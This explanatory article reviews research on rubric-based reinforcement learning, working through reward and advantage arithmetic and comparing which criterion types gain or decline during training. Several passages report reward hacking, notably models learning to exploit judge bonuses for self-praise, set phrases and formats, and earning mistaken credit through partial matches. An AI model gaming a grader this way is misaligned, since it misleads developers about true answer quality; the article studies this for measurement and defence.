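# Which rubric criteria reinforcement learning improves and which it neglects

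## What is rubric training, and how is progress on one criterion measured?

Rubric training is a form of reinforcement learning for language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. In rubric training, the reward is based on a rubric, a list of criteria usually written for one prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Developers use the method for work such as medical advice, scientific explanation and writing, where an answer can be good in some respects and bad in others.

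Since the reward is a single number, it can rise while the model improves on some criteria, stays the same on others and gets worse on a few. Measuring the change on each criterion requires looking at the separate verdicts.

### Where the method came from

In mathematics and programming, software can check a final answer or run a test suite, and training against such checks has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this also limits the method to tasks that can be checked automatically. No program can verify that advice to a patient is sound, for example. For such tasks, the usual substitute was a reward model trained on human choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need many comparisons and tend to reward length and formatting.

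Instead, they had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, and used these rubrics as the reward. They did this for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10.

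*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces rubric training to Constitutional AI (2022), which guided training with general written principles, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned short rules into rewards for safety.

In the best variant in the 2025 work, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of a separate verdict on each criterion. Most later work has still used separate verdicts and combined them in a weighted sum. Of the two methods, only the weighted sum method records a result for each criterion.

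### One training step, worked through

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril for blood pressure and a diuretic, which makes the body shed salt and water. The patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. An invented rubric for this prompt has four criteria, with weights that add up to 10.

The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of answers to the prompt, typically eight or sixteen. The answers differ because they are sampled randomly. Four answers are enough to show the arithmetic.

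| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| States that the three drugs together can injure the kidneys | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| Makes no false dosing claim | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
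| **Advantage** | | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |

The judge supplies the yes-or-no entries, but researchers prompt it in different ways. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, query the judge once per criterion and ask for a one-sentence reason before the verdict. They chose this over batching criteria after comparing cost and agreement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, submit the whole rubric in one call. They found that grading each criterion separately changed agreement with human experts on medical answers by less than 1.5 points.

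Next comes the reward, a weighted average. Write $s_{ij}=1$ if answer $i$ meets criterion $j$ and $0$ if it does not, and $w_j$ for the weight:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Answer A meets the first, second and fourth criteria, so its reward is (1 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.6. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between short and long rubrics.

Most of the studies then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer only with the others in its group. The advantage is the answer's distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

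$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

The average in the table is 0.35 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so answer A comes out at +1.39. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, rewrites the same quantity so that each criterion's share becomes visible. With $p_j$ for the fraction of the group that meets criterion $j$,

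$$A_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij}-p_j)}{\sigma_R\sum_j w_j}$$

For answer A, the blood-pressure criterion adds 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 to the sum, and the dosing criterion adds 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5. The clinician and kidney criteria add nothing because all four answers received the same verdict on them.

In the last step, the algorithm raises the probability of the text in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A cap on how far any probability can move keeps the step small, often together with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Every token (word or word fragment) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update makes both the false dose and the correct remark about blood pressure in answer C less likely. Training can separate the effects of individual criteria only over many groups.

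### Criteria with negative weights

Some rubrics describe a fault and attach a negative weight to it. The dosing criterion could read "makes a false dosing claim", with weight −3. Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that turns such criteria around, so that an answer earns the points when the fault is absent. With $g_{ij}=1$ when the judge finds that the criterion's text applies,

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0}w_j\,g_{ij}+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|\,(1-g_{ij})}{\sum_j|w_j|}$$

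The four rewards stay the same as in the table. HealthBench's own rule subtracts points for each fault and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, which gives answer A 3/7 (0.43) and answer D −2/7 (−0.29). Gunjal and colleagues do not need to subtract points because they word pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation".

The first two rules produce the same GRPO update. Within one prompt, their scores differ only by a fixed shift and a fixed scale, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This equivalence no longer holds when a rule sets negative scores to zero, as the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does, because answers C and D then both receive 0.

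Published scores, however, depend heavily on the scoring rule. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same answers from one model on HealthBench under two rules. Under the original rule, the model's score rose from 0.212 before training to 0.308 after, a gain of 9.6 points. Under the flipped rule, it rose from 0.474 to 0.539, a gain of 6.5 points.

### Easy, important and heavily weighted

People who call a criterion "easy" or "hard" tend to conflate four properties: how easily a model satisfies it, how easily a judge can check it, how much it matters to the user, and how much weight it carries.

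The advice to see a clinician is easy to check and easy to satisfy, since models give it almost unprompted. The dosing criterion is also easy to satisfy, because an answer that names no dose passes. It is harder to check when an answer does name doses, because the judge has to know the right ones. The kidney warning requires a specific link between three drugs, and a careless judge might accept an answer that connects only ibuprofen with kidney trouble. Mahmoud and colleagues found that partial matches like this were a common source of mistaken credit.

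A criterion's weight can differ from its importance because the weight is only someone's estimate. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion, then chose a weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Other rubrics weight all criteria equally. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) compared equal weights with weights that tracked importance by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, another small open model, with each kind of reward. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, weights that tracked importance improved the win rate by 40.87% over the untrained model, while equal weights improved it by 14.12%.

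Even a well-chosen weight doesn't show whether a criterion currently separates good answers from bad. Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of answers from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts and found essentially no correlation between the weight humans gave a criterion and how much the verdicts on it varied.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise with a model from educational testing. The model assumes that each answer has an underlying quality $z_i$ and that its chance of meeting criterion $j$ is $F(a_j(z_i-b_j))$, where $F$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which the chance is one half, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Neither number is a weight. The model also requires that better answers be more likely to meet every criterion. The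 dosing criterion may well violate this requirement, because a better-informed answer may mention more doses and so be more likely to get one wrong.

### Satisfaction rates and three ways of sorting

The basic measure of progress is the satisfaction rate, the share of answers that meet a criterion. *RuACT* (2026) computes it within each group, after flipping criteria with negative weights so that 100% always means full success. The rate is very rough for a single criterion because there are so few verdicts. Each ibuprofen criterion applies to one prompt and gets perhaps eight verdicts each time that prompt comes up in training.

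Researchers therefore pool criteria from many prompts. *MetaRubric* (2026) pools criteria that play the same role and averages their errors within each answer, then across answers, then across cases, so that cases with long rubrics do not dominate. Mahmoud and colleagues instead weight criteria by their points. The two methods can give different measures of progress from the same verdicts. The choice of which criteria to pool can also change the result, and the literature describes three main schemes for making it.

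One scheme sorts criteria by what they ask for. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that weight came from specific assertions, such as the blood-pressure and kidney statements in the example. The rest came from criteria on topics, lists of items, safety disclaimers and style. Absence criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, such as a false dose, carried 8.6%. In the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench, presence criteria carried 76.1% and absence criteria 22.5%.

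Criteria can also be grouped by how well the model scores on them before training. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores each criterion from 0 to 10. It classes a criterion as hard if the untrained model averages below 5 on it, easy if the average is above 8.5, and medium in between. The overall mean is a poor guide to performance on the hard criteria. Before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, averaged 8.67 over all science criteria but 2.47 on the hard ones, which is possible only because few criteria are hard.

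When criteria are sorted by a low first score, some land in the hard group through bad luck and will look better on the next measurement without any learning. *RuACT* indicates how large this effect is for criteria at the extremes. New answers from the same untrained model succeeded 1.13% of the time on a sample of criteria that none of eight earlier answers had met, and 98.25% of the time where all eight had succeeded. The drift is small at these extremes, though it could be larger for criteria near a cut-off such as 5.

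The remaining scheme classifies each criterion using only the current group of answers. A criterion is saturated if every answer meets it, unreached if none does, and informative if the verdicts differ. In the table above, the clinician criterion is saturated, the kidney criterion is unreached, and the other two are informative. Of 122,768 such observations from a medical training run of Qwen3-4B, *RuACT* counts 35.69% as saturated, 25.19% as unreached, and the remaining 39.12% as informative. These labels can change from one step to the next, and they depend on group size. If the policy gives the kidney warning in 5% of its answers, the warning will be missing from about 66% of groups of eight but only about 4% of groups of 64.

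### How a rising average can hide a falling criterion

Suppose that training changes the satisfaction rates on the ibuprofen prompt as follows, measured over a large number of answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Before | After | Effect on the average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a clinician | 1 | 90% | 100% | +1 |
| Mentions blood pressure | 2 | 50% | 90% | +8 |
| States the kidney risk | 4 | 5% | 10% | +2 |
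| Makes no false dosing claim | 3 | 70% | 50% | −6 |
| **Weighted average** | 10 | 42% | 47% | +5 |

The reward rises by five points, mostly because of one sentence about blood pressure. A developer who watches only the reward would miss that the share of answers with a false dose has risen from 30% to 50%, and that nine answers in ten still leave out the warning with the largest weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues report a case from medical training in which total rubric satisfaction rose from 29.2% to 42.7%, while satisfaction of constraints, the criteria that forbid particular content, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. Constraints made up 5.0% of the rubric weight, so their decline lowered the total by only about 0.3 percentage points.

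## Which kinds of criteria gain most?

Constraints were the only type of criterion whose score fell in that medical run. The other types gained between 3 points (factual correctness) and 35 points (safety disclaimers). Results from other models and benchmarks match only part of this ranking.

### A medical model, type by type

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection that language models wrote from reference answers. The policy sampled 16 answers per prompt, and training went through the set five times. The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. On medical answers from the untrained policy, its verdicts matched the majority vote of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 92.1% of the time. In a parallel run, a weaker judge gave far more mistaken credit, so the run with the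 strong judge shows more accurately what the model learned.

For the breakdown, they compared the untrained model with the final version on the 12,956 classified criteria, about 26 per prompt, weighted by points.

| Type | Example of what an answer must do | Weight | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | Advise the user to consult a healthcare provider before acting | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
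| Topic mention | Discuss treatment options for a disease | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Entity list | List at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific assertion | State that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and communication | Use clear language that a layperson understands | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
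| Verified correctness | Contain no medically incorrect statement | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Constraint | Invent no eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| Other | | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% | +4.6 |
| **Total** | | 100% | 29.2% | 42.7% | +13.5 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the rates beside them because of rounding.)

The first five types are presence criteria, and their combined satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The other two, verified correctness and constraints, are absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the combined rate for these two fell from 51.6% before training to 49.6% after. Recalculating it from the two rows and their weights gives slightly lower figures, 49.7% and 47.2%, which also show a decline.

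The untrained model earned only about a quarter of the disclaimer points, a surprisingly low start that left a lot of room for improvement. In the invented ibuprofen example, by contrast, nine in ten answers already advised seeing a clinician.

The figures for the two absence types are less certain than the rest. If criteria of all types carry similar weights, verified correctness covers only about 470 of the 12,956 criteria, which makes the sampling error on a before-and-after difference roughly three points. Its 2.9-point rise could therefore be noise. The fall for constraints is a little over twice its sampling error, so it is more likely to be real. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per configuration, so it is unclear how much the whole table would change in a second run.

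### Room to improve, and contribution to the total

A gain of 10 points means more for a criterion that starts at 80% than for one that starts at 20%, because less room remains. One correction is to divide the gain by the headroom, the distance to full satisfaction before training:

$$\text{share of headroom closed}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100\%-\text{before}}$$

For disclaimers this gives (60.4 − 25.6)/(100 − 25.6), or about 47%. The last column of the next table shows each type's change multiplied by its weight, as in the ibuprofen example.

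| Type | Headroom before, in points | Share closed | Contribution to the total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 74.4 | 47% | +2.9 |
| Topic mention | 65.0 | 36% | +0.8 |
| Entity list | 72.0 | 25% | +3.2 |
| Specific assertion | 78.9 | 16% | +6.2 |
| Style and communication | 45.8 | 12% | +0.6 |
| Verified correctness | 63.8 | 5% | +0.1 |
| Constraint | 40.6 | fell | −0.3 |
| Other | 80.3 | 6% | +0.1 |

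The correction does not change the ranking. Style started higher than the other presence criteria, but it still had almost 46 points of headroom and gained only an eighth of that, so being close to the ceiling does not explain its small gain.

The criteria rank differently by how much they contributed to the total rise in the score. Specific assertions closed only 16% of their headroom, but they supplied about 45% of the rise because they carry half the weight. Disclaimers supplied about 22% of the rise with 8.4% of the weight. Most of the rise came from facts, lists and topics rather than boilerplate. The trained model still missed about 57 points out of 100, 33 of them for specific assertions.

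One plausible reason for the ranking is that some lessons apply to more prompts than others. A sentence about consulting a doctor suits nearly every medical question, so the model can learn it once and reuse it, whereas the fact about plasma volume helps with very few prompts. In a further measurement that fits this explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the untrained model's prompt, and its average reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Given the criteria, the model could write most of what they required. This doesn't prove that it already had the knowledge, since a criterion that requires a specific fact usually states that fact.

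Longer answers may also explain some of the gains. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and a longer answer has more room to include what a rubric lists. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same 500 prompts over eight checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and correlated changes in length with changes in satisfaction of each type of criterion. The correlation was 0.42 for disclaimers, between 0.30 and 0.37 for the three factual types, 0.11 for style, 0.07 for correctness, and slightly negative for constraints. The types that gained most were therefore the ones most closely correlated with length. This does not show that length caused the gains or that the longer answers are better for readers.

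### The same model on physician-written rubrics

RubricHub's rubrics are machine-written and contain few absence criteria, so the pattern might not hold for other rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose rubrics the model had not seen in training. The rates below use the flipped form of negative criteria.

| Type | Weight | Before | After | Change | Share of headroom closed |
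|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 18.6% | 45.4% | 56.2% | +10.8 | 20% |
| Entity list | 12.6% | 32.5% | 43.2% | +10.7 | 16% |
| Topic mention | 4.7% | 40.1% | 48.7% | +8.6 | 14% |
| Specific assertion | 31.6% | 32.6% | 41.2% | +8.6 | 13% |
| Verified correctness | 7.8% | 68.5% | 73.2% | +4.7 | 15% |
| Style and communication | 8.6% | 59.1% | 60.3% | +1.2 | 3% |
| Constraint | 14.7% | 73.9% | 69.4% | −4.5 | fell |
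| Other | 1.4% | 55.2% | 55.9% | +0.7 | 2% |
| **Total** | 100% | 47.4% | 53.9% | +6.5 | 12% |

Disclaimers still gain the most, style still barely changes and constraints still fall, but the differences are much smaller. Disclaimers gained almost three times as much as specific assertions on RubricHub, but only a quarter more here.

Correctness also does better, closing 15% of its headroom, slightly more than specific assertions did. This rise doesn't show in the combined figure for absence criteria, which fell from 71.2% to 70.9%, because the fall in constraints cancels it. Constraints have almost three times the weight in HealthBench that they have in RubricHub, so a smaller fall takes about twice as many points off the total (0.7 instead of 0.3).

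The factual types are hard to separate. One HealthBench criterion requires the answer to explain that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions. The classifier labeled it an entity list, though it reads like a specific assertion. Small differences among topics, lists and assertions therefore mean little. The contrast between disclaimers and constraints is more reliable because those two types are easier to tell apart and the contrast appears in both sets of rubrics.

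### Instruction following

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Autorubric* that a different kind of criterion gained most. They used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions with roughly seven expert-written yes-or-no criteria per prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four fifths of the prompts for 50 steps, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and kept the rest for validation.

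Criteria on style, phrasing and format gained the most, while some criteria on content and facts remained unresolved. This seems to contradict the medical results, where style gained little. Answer length also changed differently. By step 25, the average validation answer had shrunk from 1,097 to 733 tokens, so gains on surface features evidently don't require longer answers.

The evidence behind this ranking is thin. Rao and Callison-Burch, who describe the breakdown as exploratory, sorted the criteria by keywords and calculated the category rates from four groups of answers per checkpoint. With about seven criteria per prompt, four groups cover only about 30 different criteria, spread over several categories.

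The overall gain was also small. The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, chosen because it scored highest of ten checkpoints on those same prompts, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. With newly generated answers and GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the gain at step 25 shrank from 3.9 points to 2.3, too small to distinguish from chance. The run is a reason to doubt that style always improves less than other criteria, but it cannot establish that style usually improves most.

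The results might conflict because the two settings differ in whether the prompt states the requirement. In an instruction-following benchmark, a style or format criterion typically checks something the user requested in the prompt. A medical policy has to learn from rewards alone that the rubric favours plain language. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Results by HealthBench axis

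HealthBench has its own way of sorting criteria. Each one belongs to one of five axes, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines as follows:

- **Accuracy** covers factual correctness and proper signals of uncertainty.
- **Completeness** asks whether the answer includes all the important information.
- **Context awareness** concerns the user's role, location and earlier messages, and whether the model asks for missing details.
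- **Communication quality** covers clarity, structure and a suitable technical level.
- **Instruction following** covers specific requests, such as a particular format.

Each axis can include criteria of more than one of the types above. The kidney warning in the ibuprofen example could count towards completeness, and a false dose would count against accuracy. An accuracy score can therefore rise because the model states more correct facts, makes fewer errors, or both.

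In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on medical dialogues with machine-written rubrics. The smallest run used about 2,000 dialogues with 25,020 criteria, and the largest used about 28,000 dialogues. They tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 hardest conversations in HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

For comparison, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, trained a medical model without rubrics. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate answers from a much larger medical model, then applied reinforcement learning with multiple-choice questions, rewarding it mainly for choosing the right option.

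| Axis | Wang and colleagues: untrained | 2,000 dialogues | 28,000 dialogues | Vitabile and colleagues: untrained | Trained without rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 64.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 25.4 | 50.7 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 43.7 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 53.4 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 | 42.1 | 74.6 | 71.3 |

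The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, as the gap between the untrained models suggests, so only the changes within each set are informative. A score of zero may also stand for a negative total, because HealthBench sets negative totals to zero. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that on the hard subset this happens to almost every method tried on open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. If the true starting score for context awareness was below zero, it rose by more than the table indicates.

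In the smallest run, rubric training raised completeness by 37 points and accuracy by 8. In the medical table, too, responses improved mainly by including more. Communication quality fell by 12 points in the smallest run and by 15 in the largest. The training rubrics did cover communication, since the prompt used to generate them included instructions to write criteria on clarity, conciseness and wording. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to safety constraints in the rubrics but do not isolate that cause.

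The grader probably didn't cause the pattern. During development, Wang and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B to score an unfiltered run on the smaller dataset. The changes were smaller but in the same directions. Completeness rose from 3.5 to 23.8 and accuracy from 19.7 to 24.0, while communication quality fell from 57.7 to 53.3.

They also sorted the results by conversation theme. In the smallest run, scores on emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 39.9. This resembles the large gain in disclaimers, since both involve sending the user to a professional. Scores on response depth, which tests whether the level of detail suits the question, rose only from 5.1 to 6.6. Each theme covers whole conversations rather than single criteria, so this is weaker evidence about kinds of criteria.

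The model trained without rubrics also gained most on context awareness and completeness, gained less on accuracy and got worse on communication quality, so rubric rewards cannot be the only source of this pattern. Part of it may arise because small models start out on HealthBench poor at covering everything a physician would want but already fairly good at communication. The imitated model's own tendencies may also have carried over. Vitabile and colleagues chose that model largely because it outscored the alternatives on HealthBench.

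In the runs by Wang and colleagues, accuracy rose, though more slowly than completeness. The runs therefore did not show the trade-off behind a common criticism of weighted sums, which Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They warn that a single summed reward may lead a model to sacrifice a hard quality such as accuracy for an easier one such as completeness. Their own measurements suggest that accuracy offers almost as much to learn from at the outset. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt from an untrained Qwen3-4B, the reward variance was 0.17 for accuracy and 0.18 for completeness. Communication quality, the axis that got worse in training, had the lowest variance of the five, but only slightly, at 0.16.

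### Do format, tone and mentions come first?

People often say that a model trained on rubrics learns format, tone and mentions before substance. This can mean that criteria for format, tone and mentions gain the most or that they gain the earliest.

The claim about the size of gains holds well for topic mentions and disclaimers in the RubricHub results, but less clearly on HealthBench. It does not hold for tone in medicine, where style criteria gained little and communication quality fell. It may hold for tone in instruction following, if the small AdvancedIF sample is representative. Format is harder to assess because Mahmoud and colleagues count formatting and plain language as one type, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

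Comparing only the first and last models doesn't show when each kind of criterion improved. Disclaimers could have made their whole 35-point gain in the first 50 steps or in the last 50. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked HealthBench satisfaction over 11 checkpoints. Presence criteria climbed steeply while absence criteria stayed flat, so the split between the two groups developed during training rather than appearing only in the final model. The total had made about 60% of its eventual peak gain by step 125. Neither result shows the order in which disclaimers, style and specific facts improved.

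The best evidence on the order in which models learn rewarded features comes from an experiment on flawed judges. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They defined a feature's onset as the first training step by which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

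On an instruction-following dataset, the model began to exploit the bonus for particular words at step 116, for the format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. It did not exploit the bonus for blessings during the run. On HealthBench, the model tended to take up blessings and particular words early and self-praise late, and it never took up the format. Features that were more common in successful answers during the first 60 steps tended to spread sooner, which partly explains the order.

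The model learned the format slowly even after discovering it. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the required format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. A demanding format can thus take longer to learn than a choice of words, so not all surface features are learned first. The comparison with rubrics is imperfect because the bonus rewarded the same feature on every prompt, whereas a format criterion may appear in only some rubrics.

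## Do the hard criteria fall behind?

Criteria of the same type can differ widely in how often a model meets them before training. One specific assertion may appear in nine out of ten answers and another in none. When researchers group criteria by this starting rate instead of by type, the hard ones, which start low, usually gain more points than the easy ones but still end far below them.

### Three ways to fall behind

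Suppose training raises the share of answers that include the kidney warning in the ibuprofen example from 5% to 45%, and the share that advise seeing a clinician from 90% to 98%. The warning, which is the hard criterion, gained more points than the advice (40 versus 8), but its final level is still far lower. It also closed a smaller share of its headroom, gaining 40 of the 95 points available (42%), while the advice gained 8 of 10 (80%).

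Users notice the final level on each criterion, and the weighted points gained determine how much the reward rises. The share of headroom gained is the closest test of whether training works as well on hard criteria as on easy ones, but it is unreliable when little headroom is left.

### Hard, medium and easy criteria in six runs

Huang and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 general prompts and, separately, on 10,000 science prompts. Each run lasted 500 steps, with eight answers per prompt. Their paper proposes weights that change during training, but the results below come only from its runs with fixed weights.

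The fixed-weight runs combined the judge's scores into a weighted sum. Unlike the usual method, they then based the reward on how an answer's sum compared with those of the other seven answers. An answer earned two points for a clear win and one for a narrow win, with matching penalties for losses.

The table shows mean scores out of 10 before and after training, grouped by the untrained model's score (hard below 5, easy above 8.5).

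| Prompts | Model | Hard | Medium | Easy | Pass rate after, hard | Pass rate after, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 → 5.24 | 7.65 → 7.92 | 9.37 → 9.51 | 39.2% | 88.6% |
| General | Qwen3-8B | 2.87 → 4.82 | 7.67 → 7.99 | 9.31 → 9.45 | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| General | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 → 4.27 | 7.69 → 7.98 | 9.32 → 9.46 | 29.4% | 88.1% |
| Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.68 → 6.22 | 7.59 → 8.11 | 9.34 → 9.48 | 39.0% | 89.3% |
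| Science | Qwen3-8B | 2.58 → 4.92 | 7.69 → 8.11 | 9.25 → 9.39 | 41.6% | 88.4% |
| Science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.47 → 4.85 | 7.76 → 7.89 | 9.28 → 9.42 | 38.4% | 88.7% |

Hard criteria gained between 1.5 and 2.5 points, medium ones between 0.1 and 0.5, and easy ones 0.14 in every run. But in four of the six runs, hard criteria still finished with an average score below 5, the cutoff used to classify them as hard.

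The pass rates show a similar gap between hard and easy criteria at the end of training. They are less exact than the means, because an answer passes by exceeding a threshold that may differ between the two groups. The untrained models have no pass rates, so these figures do not show how much the models improved.

Each model's own scores determined which criteria counted as hard, so the rows cover different sets of criteria. They therefore don't show that larger models did worse on the same hard criteria.

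If the overall mean is a plain average over criteria, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts imply that only about 3% of criteria were hard. A two-point gain on them adds about 0.06 to the overall mean, which rose by 0.27. The small share of hard criteria may explain why Huang and colleagues describe the fixed-weight gains as mild when they divide criteria into fifths by headroom. The fifth with the most headroom must also contain many medium criteria.

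The gains came with much longer answers. Average length grew about threefold for Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts and sixfold for Qwen3-30B-A3B on science. As in the medical run, length may explain some of the improvement.

### Why a low start makes gains look large

Part of the difference in points gained comes from the scale. The easy criteria in the first row started at 9.37, so they could gain at most 0.63 points, while the hard ones could gain up to 6.76. If training closed a fifth of this headroom for both groups, the hard criteria would gain 1.35 points and the easy ones 0.13. Comparing the share of headroom closed corrects for this ceiling effect.

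| Prompts | Model | Headroom closed, hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 11% | 22% |
| General | Qwen3-8B | 27% | 14% | 20% |
| General | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% | 13% | 21% |
| Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 22% | 21% |
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 19% |
| Science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32% | 6% | 19% |

On this measure, the hard criteria improved at least as much as the easy ones, and the medium criteria improved the least in five of the six runs.

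However, the figures for easy criteria depend heavily on the assumed maximum score. A judge may rarely give a perfect 10, even to an excellent answer. If the highest realistic average were 9.6, the easy criteria in the first row would have closed 61% of their headroom and the hard ones 31%, which reverses the order.

The other distortion is regression to the mean, the effect of unlucky first scores, which can be large near a cut-off. Suppose a model meets a criterion in 30% of its answers, and a researcher calls a criterion hard if at most two of eight answers meet it. This criterion will count as hard about 55% of the time, and when it does, its average rate in those eight answers is only 18%. Eight new answers from the same model would average 30%, an apparent gain of 12 points without any training. Similarly, a criterion with a true rate of 70% can count as easy after a lucky first sample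 and then appear to get worse.

Huang and colleagues appear to have used the same untrained answers both to form the groups and to set the starting scores, which would inflate the gains on hard criteria and shrink those on easy ones. In the first row, hard criteria started about five points below the overall mean of 8.21. By a rough calculation, if chance accounted for a tenth of the variation between criteria, about half a point of the two-point gain would be spurious. If it accounted for two fifths, the whole gain would be. We don't know how much of the variation was due to chance, so the fact that hard criteria closed a larger share of their headroom is only weak evidence that they learn as well as easy ones. The finding that hard criteria finish low is much safer, since this bias would not produce it.

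The simplest remedy is to sort criteria into groups with one set of answers and measure their starting level with another. Researchers can also fix the groups at the start and compare only later checkpoints, each with new answers. Comparing two trained models on the same groups works too, because the luck that formed the groups affects each model's measured change equally.

### The same criteria at three checkpoints

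Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare later checkpoints in *RISE-RL*. Their own method gives the model hints about missed criteria early in training, but they also followed an ordinary run of Qwen3-4B with a weighted-sum reward. They sampled eight answers from the untrained model for each of 16 health questions, which had 391 criteria in total. They classed the 230 criteria met by at most two answers as difficult and the 100 met by at least six as well-satisfied.

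The groups then stayed fixed, and each checkpoint produced eight new answers per question. Satisfaction in the ordinary run developed as follows.

| Step | All criteria | Difficult | Well-satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.79% | 16.05% | 78.10% |
| 200 | 43.86% | 21.08% | 81.05% |
| 300 | 46.77% | 25.89% | 82.52% |

Between steps 100 and 300, difficult criteria gained 9.8 points and well-satisfied ones gained 4.4. The gap narrowed only from 62 to 57 points. After 300 steps, the average difficult criterion still appeared in about one answer in four, roughly the cut-off for calling a criterion difficult.

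Difficult criteria closed 12% of the headroom they had at step 100, while well-satisfied ones closed 20%, which is the opposite of the result in most of the runs by Huang and colleagues. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the answers at all three checkpoints were new. However, the sample is small, and the calculation leaves out the first 100 steps, when progress may have been different.

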